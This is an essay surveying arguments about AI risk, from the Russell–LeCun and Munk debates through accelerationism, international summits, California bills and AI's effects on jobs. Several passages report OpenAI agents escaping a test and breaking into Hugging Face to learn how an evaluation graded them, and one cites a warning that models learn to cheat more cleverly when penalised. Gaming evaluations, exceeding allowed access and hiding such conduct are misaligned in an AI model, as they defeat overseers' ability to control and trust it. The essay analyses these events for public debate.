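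Stuart Russell answered LeCun on Facebook that autumn with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. By the logic of instrumental convergence, the robot would resist being switched off even if it had no desire for power. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people would correct any flaws they found. The two men therefore agree about the badly designed robot but disagree about whether developers will think of the right safeguards in time. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which is much closer to Russell's robot than to a machine that desires power.

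### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued before a sold-out hall in Toronto against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines might soon surpass people, that someone could misuse them or lose control of them, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent this. They did not claim that catastrophe was certain. LeCun answered that engineers would give AI goals and guardrails that kept it subservient, and would improve these step by step, as they had done with aircraft safety. If criminals built dangerous AI, he expected the defenders to have better systems. This is an argument that the problem can be solved, and Bengio and Tegmark could accept it and still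 want the problem solved first.

Mitchell doubted that there was a problem to solve. A participant in the online discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalls that she called the risk "ungrounded speculation", on the grounds that past fears had been overblown. Overblown fears in the past are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they can't show that the current fear is wrong.

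Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% changed their opinions, which would make the final vote about 64% to 36%. The technology blog Global Nerdy put the opponents' gain at 4%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A shift this small is weak evidence of whose arguments were better, especially since vote totals don't show how many people switched in each direction.

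### Marcus on unreliability

Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but argues from the mistakes they make. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reprints a list he drafted in the summer of 2025. The models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and a $55 Atari console could beat them at the game. They also made things up, and OpenAI's o3 did so more than its predecessors. Marcus blames a weakness he first described in 1998, that neural networks cope badly with circumstances unlike those in their training. In his account, developers had no principled remedy and were adding more data and hoping for the best. He wrote that it "beggars belief" to expect them to fix every one of these faults within 24 to 36 months.

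Parts of the list soon went out of date. Marcus saw no evidence that language models could outcompete scientists or technologists at anything but menial work "like autocomplete for coding", and he found hardly any field in which they acted without human intervention. AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to.

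His broader complaint has held up better. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The essay draws on two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

However, unreliable AI can still be dangerous. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose one time in 20 is no use to a hospital, but a hacking agent that fails 19 times in 20 may still be a serious threat because it can easily try again. Marcus does not find unreliability reassuring, and wants far more work on safety. He says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time.

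By 2026 Marcus was directing much of his anger at people who say AGI is imminent. He wrote *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* after Amodei refused to let the American military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks these people helped bring this about, and that they sped AI up when they had wanted to slow it down. He argues that by saying language models would soon transform the world, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity". The companies then became rich, the White House came to see their products as vital to the nation, and the government began using unreliable software in war.

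Marcus's claim about governments is plausible, since Vice President Vance read "AI 2027" and worried about China. But Marcus offers little evidence that warnings made the difference. ChatGPT's popularity would have attracted investors anyway, and armies want software that can pick out targets whether or not AGI is near. Marcus, who signed the pause letter, says only that hype was "perhaps" part of Hegseth's motive. He also approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who said the warners' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". Some months later, OpenAI lost control of its agents, the kind of failure the warners had predicted.

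### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a calmer conclusion without assuming that AI will stay weak. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large but gradual effects. Some readers came round to their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might have misunderstood it, since the forecast never depended on AI progress stalling.

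*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people tend to merge. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models leading to AI code editors, then to individuals making their own simple apps, and perhaps eventually to software tailored to each user. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in invention need not cause sudden diffusion.

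AI products develop slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and refining the software, but this took more than two decades because companies could safely expand testing only after the previous round had gone well. Exam results are a poor measure of such products. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work requires judgement.

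People are also slow to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Caution slows adoption further in places like hospitals, with good reason. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

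Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. Those who warn about AI expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making its goals match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that power, using methods that don't depend on knowing its goals. For example, a bank can require approval before even a highly capable program moves money. Other methods include audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

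Slow diffusion gives people time to apply such controls. Organisations normally let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial interest to help, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Of the four self-driving companies they compare, Waymo was the most cautious and did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, since it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. They also leave out military AI, a large omission given Marcus's worries.

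Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because although this might help against a superintelligence, it would concentrate power if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer resilience, such as better cyber defences, which would be useful in either case.

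### The warners' replies

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", disputed six of these claims in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, starting with slow diffusion. Official adoption can be a misleading measure of actual use, since a hospital may spend years approving a diagnostic tool while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones.

Alexander also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. He argued that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because human ability comes from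 tools, and those tools now include AI.

If their answer always counts AI as part of what people can do, AI can hardly ever surpass people, and the conclusion follows from the definition. *Reason* accused Yudkowsky and Soares of doing the same with "intelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to believe that people are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, though Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that use charity, because people often give willingly.

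The two sides also differ over recursive self-improvement. Alexander treats it as central, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to it and that a better design could not remove the obstacles outside the machine. Their first claim now looks doubtful. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that many people had sharply shortened their timelines after a report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research, although he thought some had overreacted. Faster research does not refute the claim about outside obstacles, which concerns factories, laboratories and laws.

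But AI could do serious harm before diffusion begins. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment. A model may be able to reach the internet while it is still on its developer's computers, before the developer has to win over customers or satisfy regulators.

### After the break-ins

In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics" and that he was glad people were doing research on extinction. He still expected the great changes from AI to take decades. After the interview, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test before anyone had deployed them.

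Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September, conceding that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. A year earlier they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now said that control was not a solved problem and would keep pace with AI only if companies and governments invested enough in it.

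They kept the framework. They argued that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so the remedy was to make companies use them, through legal liability and standards for how companies are run. They also thought the incidents supported their view that AI's dangers grow gradually. The agents had misbehaved openly while they were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, and the public had reacted fiercely.

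Their point about precautions is fair, but it also weakens the original essay's argument, which relied on commercial interest to make companies careful. OpenAI's controls failed even though the company had strong commercial reasons not to attack another firm.

Christiano (2026), by contrast, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the agents in the same events followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he thinks, were that they did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to seize full control. He also warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that continues, later agents may be better than these at hiding what they have done. That would be a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's case for gradual danger, which depends on people noticing the early failures.

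## The case that fear of AI does more harm than AI

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly calm about AI partly because they expect it to spread slowly. Accelerationists want it to spread fast and think fear is the main obstacle. They argue that AI will save lives and make people richer, so delaying it also harms people. They add that most past panics over technology were mistaken, that restricting AI would leave control of it to a few companies or a government, and that China will keep developing AI even if America slows down.

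### Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

Marc Andreessen made his name with the Netscape web browser and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published the best-known reply to it, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He starts from the finding that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, and argues that AI would give everyone extra intelligence. Every child would have a patient tutor, every scientist an assistant, and every general an adviser that could prevent needless deaths. He therefore calls developing AI "a moral obligation".

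Andreessen dismisses the danger of extinction as a "category error". Like LeCun, he thinks machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, objects that this argument makes a remarkable number of questionable assumptions in one sentence. A chess program defends its king without being alive. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out in notes on the essay that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when it is helping people but treats it as mere code when someone suggests it might hurt them.

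Andreessen also asks what observation would prove the warners wrong. That is a better objection, because they seldom name one.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that could have saved them was slowed down. It looks forward to 50 billion people on Earth, and then more on other planets. Andreessen insists that he is not a utopian and that his philosophy is not political. Meyer (2023) rejects both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

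The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes two pseudonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, who helped start effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". The name plays on effective altruism. The earliest known account of e/acc is a newsletter that the two published with two others in May 2022. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that @BasedBeffJezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

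The founders drew on a theory that life arose because it helps the universe use up energy. They concluded that civilisation should use as much energy as it can and spread through space, and that AGI is the way to do it. They think many competing AGIs would be safer than a few that governments supervise. Some also seem untroubled that AI might replace people as the dominant species.

Another of the patron saints is Nick Land, an English philosopher who wanted capitalism and technology to speed up even if humanity did not survive. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but says that the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Someone who doesn't mind humanity being superseded can accept the pessimists' whole forecast and still want to go faster. That person disagrees with the pessimists about values, whereas most optimists about AI disagree with them about facts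 and forecasts.

### The price of delay

Nuclear power is the manifesto's best example of fear doing harm. Andreessen blames nuclear power's failure to spread on the "Precautionary Principle", the idea that inventors should show a technology is safe before they use it. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. These deaths drew far less attention than the Chernobyl accident.

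Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, a slowdown would mostly hurt the public.

However, most people who warn about AI don't want to stop the systems that would prevent these deaths. The pause letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, not driverless cars or programs that predict the shapes of proteins. New drugs also require years of trials, so delaying the most powerful models by a year would not necessarily delay a cure by a year.

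Suppose, though, that the accelerationists are right about the benefits, and that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying AI by a year would lose about 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI prevented only one death in ten, the threshold would be about 0.07 points.

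These thresholds are low, but a delay might not meet them, because six months in which nobody learns how to control AI might not reduce the risk at all. The dispute is about how large the danger is and whether extra time would reduce it. The investor Elad Gil distinguishes disasters that humanity would survive, in which people could at worst shut down every data centre and start again, from those it would not. Andreessen's argument works well for the first kind.

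Economic growth is a weaker reason to take the risk than longer life. In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. If each doubling of income made people happier by the same amount, they might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if extra money matters much less to people who are already rich, which many economists consider more realistic, they should accept very little risk. If AI also lengthened lives, high risks could become acceptable again, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

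Nick Bostrom has argued on both sides. In 2003 he wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because of all the people who might live in the future. In 2026 he considered only people alive now. They will all die without a major medical advance, so he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He still thought a short pause near the end of development could be worthwhile. A permanent ban looks much worse if only people alive now count, because they would all die under it. The accelerationists' case therefore depends partly on whether people who do not exist yet should count.

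### The record of past panics

Andreessen writes that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He relies on the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper stories about such scares, and links to its article on Norbert Wiener to show that people have panicked about AI before.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, had developed this argument in a 2013 law journal article on "technopanics". He took the word from the media scholar Alice Marwick, who had used it for the alarm over sexual predators on the social network MySpace. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries block social networks. The bill died in the Senate, and a task force of researchers and companies later found that bullying by other children was a more common danger than sexual predators.

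Thierer argued that this keeps happening because older people distrust what the young enjoy, bad news sells more newspapers, and campaigners and companies can profit from fear. In his account, people then usually demand that inventors prove their products harmless in advance. The losses from this are easy to overlook because nobody misses an invention that never appeared. He would rather teach people to cope with new technology, and use existing laws against fraud or negligence when someone gets hurt. In 2017 he, Andrea O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell applied the same reasoning to AI, and recommended that governments let developers experiment freely unless there was strong evidence of serious harm.

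But an archive of panics is a biased sample. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm, and if so, why those people aren't in the Pessimists Archive. One person who did was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The United States did not fully ban it in cars until 1996. Other warnings look exaggerated because people acted on them, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

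The record has a more basic flaw when the warning is of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record that it had come true. Any archive will therefore contain only false alarms and open questions. The record gives good reason to doubt newspaper scares and supports Thierer's remedy where a mistake can be corrected, but it provides very little evidence about the chance of an irreversible one. Wiener's warning is also an odd example of a failed one, since he was worried about machines more capable than any that existed in his lifetime.

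### Who would hold the power

Accelerationists also think the remedies proposed by people who warn about AI are dangerous. They argue that if only a few approved companies may build the most powerful AI, those companies, or the government that approves them, will have power over everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg has made this his main argument. In July 2026 Meta began an advertising campaign for optimism about AI, using the phrase "betting on people" (Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). A 6,500-word essay followed on 10 August.

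Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* predicts superintelligence within a few years. Zuckerberg is surprised that so many AI developers are "so filled with doom", and asks why anyone who believed that AI would make most people irrelevant would rush to build it. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things, so he proposes giving everyone their own. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the hackers would find and repair the weak points.

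The Hugging Face break-in gives him some support. According to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but they treated its logs as potentially malicious. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

His argument is weaker for biology. Two lawyers in a courtroom have similar jobs, but someone who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Meta admits in its essay that there are few precedents, and says the approach should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but with a pathogen that spreads easily, the first example could be a catastrophe.

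Zuckerberg also concedes far more than Andreessen does to people who warn about AI. Andreessen says that AI has no goals, while Zuckerberg writes that any AI improving itself is by definition pursuing its own goals. He adds that such a system might become more powerful than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. He wants companies to keep most computing power working for people, watch these systems closely and coordinate if one behaves harmfully. His plan requires rival companies to cooperate under pressure, and those who warn about AI doubt that they will.

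He is also too confident about alignment. He argues that people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust, so if billions use them, developers must have solved alignment. But people often trust products they shouldn't, and an agent could serve its user well for years before it had an opportunity to do otherwise.

Daly, a software writer, says control by an elite and distribution by Meta are not the only options. Governments could require independent audits, make companies pay for harm their products cause, or regulate only the riskiest uses. A critic in an Associated Press report by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supports open models but thinks that if everyone used Meta's, only Meta would benefit. Zuckerberg proposes to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety rules for new models, but he still controls the company.

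### The rival that will not wait

In 2023 Andreessen already considered a Chinese victory in AI a greater danger than AI itself, because he expected China's government to use the technology to control people. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Meta argues in its essay that competitors copy new methods so quickly that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and that a rule delaying American models by one month could let foreign ones overtake them.

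If the United States slowed AI development and China did not, people who warn about AI would gain little. Most of them accept this, which is why they ask for a treaty. But building advanced AI first helps a country only if it can control the system, because one that escapes its developers' control is just as dangerous to Americans whether it was built in California or Beijing.

Zuckerberg concedes that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking extra time "may lead to safer solutions". His enthusiasm for open models is also in tension with his worry about China, because Chinese laboratories can download those models too.

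Accelerationists disagree about chips as well. Zuckerberg wants to keep the export controls that stop China from buying the best ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has opposed such controls. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that he clashed with Dario Amodei over them in May 2025, after Anthropic argued for stricter enforcement and described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnant bellies and alongside live lobsters. Zuckerberg and Huang both say America must stay ahead, and each favours the policy that suits his company.

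### Huang, and the money on each side

Huang objects mainly to the fear itself. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". He argued that if 90% of the messages people hear are about the end of the world, they will be too scared to make the investments that would make AI safer and more useful. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop* quotes him asking why some executives want regulations that would "suffocate startups".

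Huang was more moderate then than he later became. In the same interview, he called it "too simplistic" to dismiss everything the doomers said, and granted that much of it was sensible (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). In July he called the idea of a coming singularity "made up" (Entrepreneur, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*). By September, after a new round of extinction warnings, he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspected that the people predicting it had "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

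No evidence could justify a figure of exactly zero for a technology that nobody has built yet. Huang's claim about investment is also hard to believe, because he made it when Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion, after three years of prominent warnings. Fear may have discouraged some particular kind of safety work, but he gave no figures to show this.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has tried to document ulterior reasons for the warnings about AI. In 2023 she reported that two campaign groups had surveyed the public to find which descriptions of the danger worked best on which kinds of people. That December she estimated that donors from the effective altruism movement had spent about half a billion dollars on organisations that work on existential risk from AI. In her account, the seemingly independent voices largely belong to one network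 with a few rich funders.

Her work usefully corrects the picture of scientists speaking out alone, and journalists should tell readers who pays the experts they quote. But funding explains how a message spread without settling whether it is true. Wiener and Good had no such donors, and Hinton gave up a well-paid job. Any campaign, including Meta's, also tests its messages.

The other side has far more money. The advertising trade site PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Meta takes in more each day than the half a billion dollars Weiss-Blatt cites. Entrepreneur puts Huang's fortune at $173 billion. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, hardly any prominent person on either side would be credible.

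### The same charge for opposite ends

Accelerationists and present-harm critics often use the same words to attack people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Both call these warnings science fiction and suspect that they serve the companies that issue them. Huang has said that some of the most popular stories about AI distract people from the truth. Landymore mocks Huang for most of his article but agrees that apocalyptic warnings tend to distract from AI's "more mundane issues".

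Gebru and her colleagues want extinction talk to stop so that governments will deal with stolen data, biased software and exploited workers, while Andreessen wants governments to stop listening to it and leave developers alone. His manifesto lists "existential risk" as one of the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign", along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", fields in which many critics of AI's present harms work.

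The critics consider Andreessen's promises another kind of hype. The newsletter Disconnect described his 2023 essay as part of the industry's habit of using "misleading futuristic visions" to make huge profits. The two sides would also disagree about a law requiring companies to disclose their training data, which DAIR's statement asks for and Andreessen would see as another obstacle to progress.

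## From extinction to jobs, security and an investment bubble, late 2023 to mid-2026

When Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, governments were paying more attention to the people he was attacking than to him. Two weeks later, Rishi Sunak hosted ministers, executives and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration on AI that did not contain the word "risk". People still worried about AI, but their worries had shifted towards jobs, share prices, children, electricity bills and hackers.

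### What governments called the risk

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or through "unintended issues of control". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but also mentioned bias and privacy. The word "extinction" did not appear in the declaration, even though the people warning of it were at the height of their influence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader in the discussion *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover or everyone's death.

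They came closest to getting the idea into a summit statement at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers listed abilities that could make a model a "severe" risk. These included helping terrorists or other private groups make chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to propose thresholds for such risks before the following summit, in France. According to the record of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed the statement, but China did not.

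France renamed the event, which it held in Paris in February 2025. The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) contains no thresholds, and the only dangers it calls risks are those "to information integrity". Most of it is about sharing AI with poorer countries, keeping a few companies from dominating the market, preparing for changes in work and limiting the energy AI uses. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the statement did too little about national security.

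Vice President Vance objected to the whole subject of AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the companies already on top and could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that AI would never replace human beings, and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to regulate AI. The think tank R Street, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed it as a break from the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier summits.

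India held the fourth summit in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the accompanying investment at $200 billion. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which suggests that it contained little anyone could object to. The declaration refers to "potential security aspects" that need further study and to AI's growing demand for energy. The rest is about access, growth, science and skills, which it promotes mostly through voluntary schemes.

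| Summit | Dangers in the text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control; cyberattack, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Chemical and biological weapons; models that deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
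| Paris, February 2025 | Damage to reliable information; inequality between countries, market concentration, energy use, changes in work | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unspecified "security aspects"; demand for energy and natural resources | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, Britain and China |

Summit declarations are a rough guide to what governments think, since the host chooses the theme and everyone has to accept the wording. Governments also kept funding scientific advice about loss of control through the international AI safety report, which they commissioned at Bletchley and Bengio leads. But ministers who had wanted thresholds for severe risks in 2024 endorsed nothing similar in the next two declarations.

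Britain and the United States also renamed the AI safety institutes they had set up around the time of Bletchley to test new models. Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed his the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre's work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

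The dangers that remained after the renaming were thus among those cited in extinction warnings. Bias, a central concern of critics focused on present harms, did not gain attention when governments stopped talking about extinction. This is some evidence against the idea that talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from bias, though the Trump administration was hostile to work on bias for its own reasons.

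### A boardroom and a bill

Extinction warnings lost some of their standing inside the industry as early as November 2023. Two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled a non-profit whose duty was to humanity, not investors, and two of the directors who voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Many commentators therefore described the affair as a coup by people afraid of AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

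The law firm that later investigated the dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the board had not acted over the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. So the dismissal was probably not an attempt to stop a dangerous technology. But it showed that the board, which was answerable only to humanity, could not overrule the staff and investors of a successful company. Anyone who had hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would restrain it in an emergency now had to rely on the law instead.

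The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The state could have sued developers that failed to do so. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

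Opponents argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone could download. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. His objection makes sense for a hiring program or a medical chatbot, where the danger depends on the use. It is weaker for the system the bill's supporters feared, one more capable than any yet built, because such a system will probably be expensive to build and may do harm before anyone puts it to use.

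A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. California's legislators were still concerned about catastrophic risks, but they settled for disclosure requirements.

### Jobs

Amodei gave the best-known warning about jobs in May 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports his prediction that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He thought unemployment might reach 20%. The prediction has since been overstated, as Hawking's was. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 SIEPR policy brief by three Stanford researchers, omits "entry-level" and says he predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs.

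Two weeks after Amodei's warning, Jensen Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang expected AI to change everyone's job, and to create work by making companies more productive. People could check the two men's forecasts about office work against monthly statistics, which they could not do with a forecast of extinction.

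By June 2026 the people who had made the warnings were withdrawing them. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* quotes Altman saying that OpenAI's leaders had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work. Amodei now thought that cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. Axios noted that OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, were both rumoured to be about to go public, and that consumers had turned against AI.

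The employment figures had not improved along with the executives' tone. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues track millions of American workers through records from the payroll company ADP. In August 2026 they updated their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), with data up to June. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

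The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new version, that after November 2022 employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, hence a gap of 19%. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it to help them do the task themselves.

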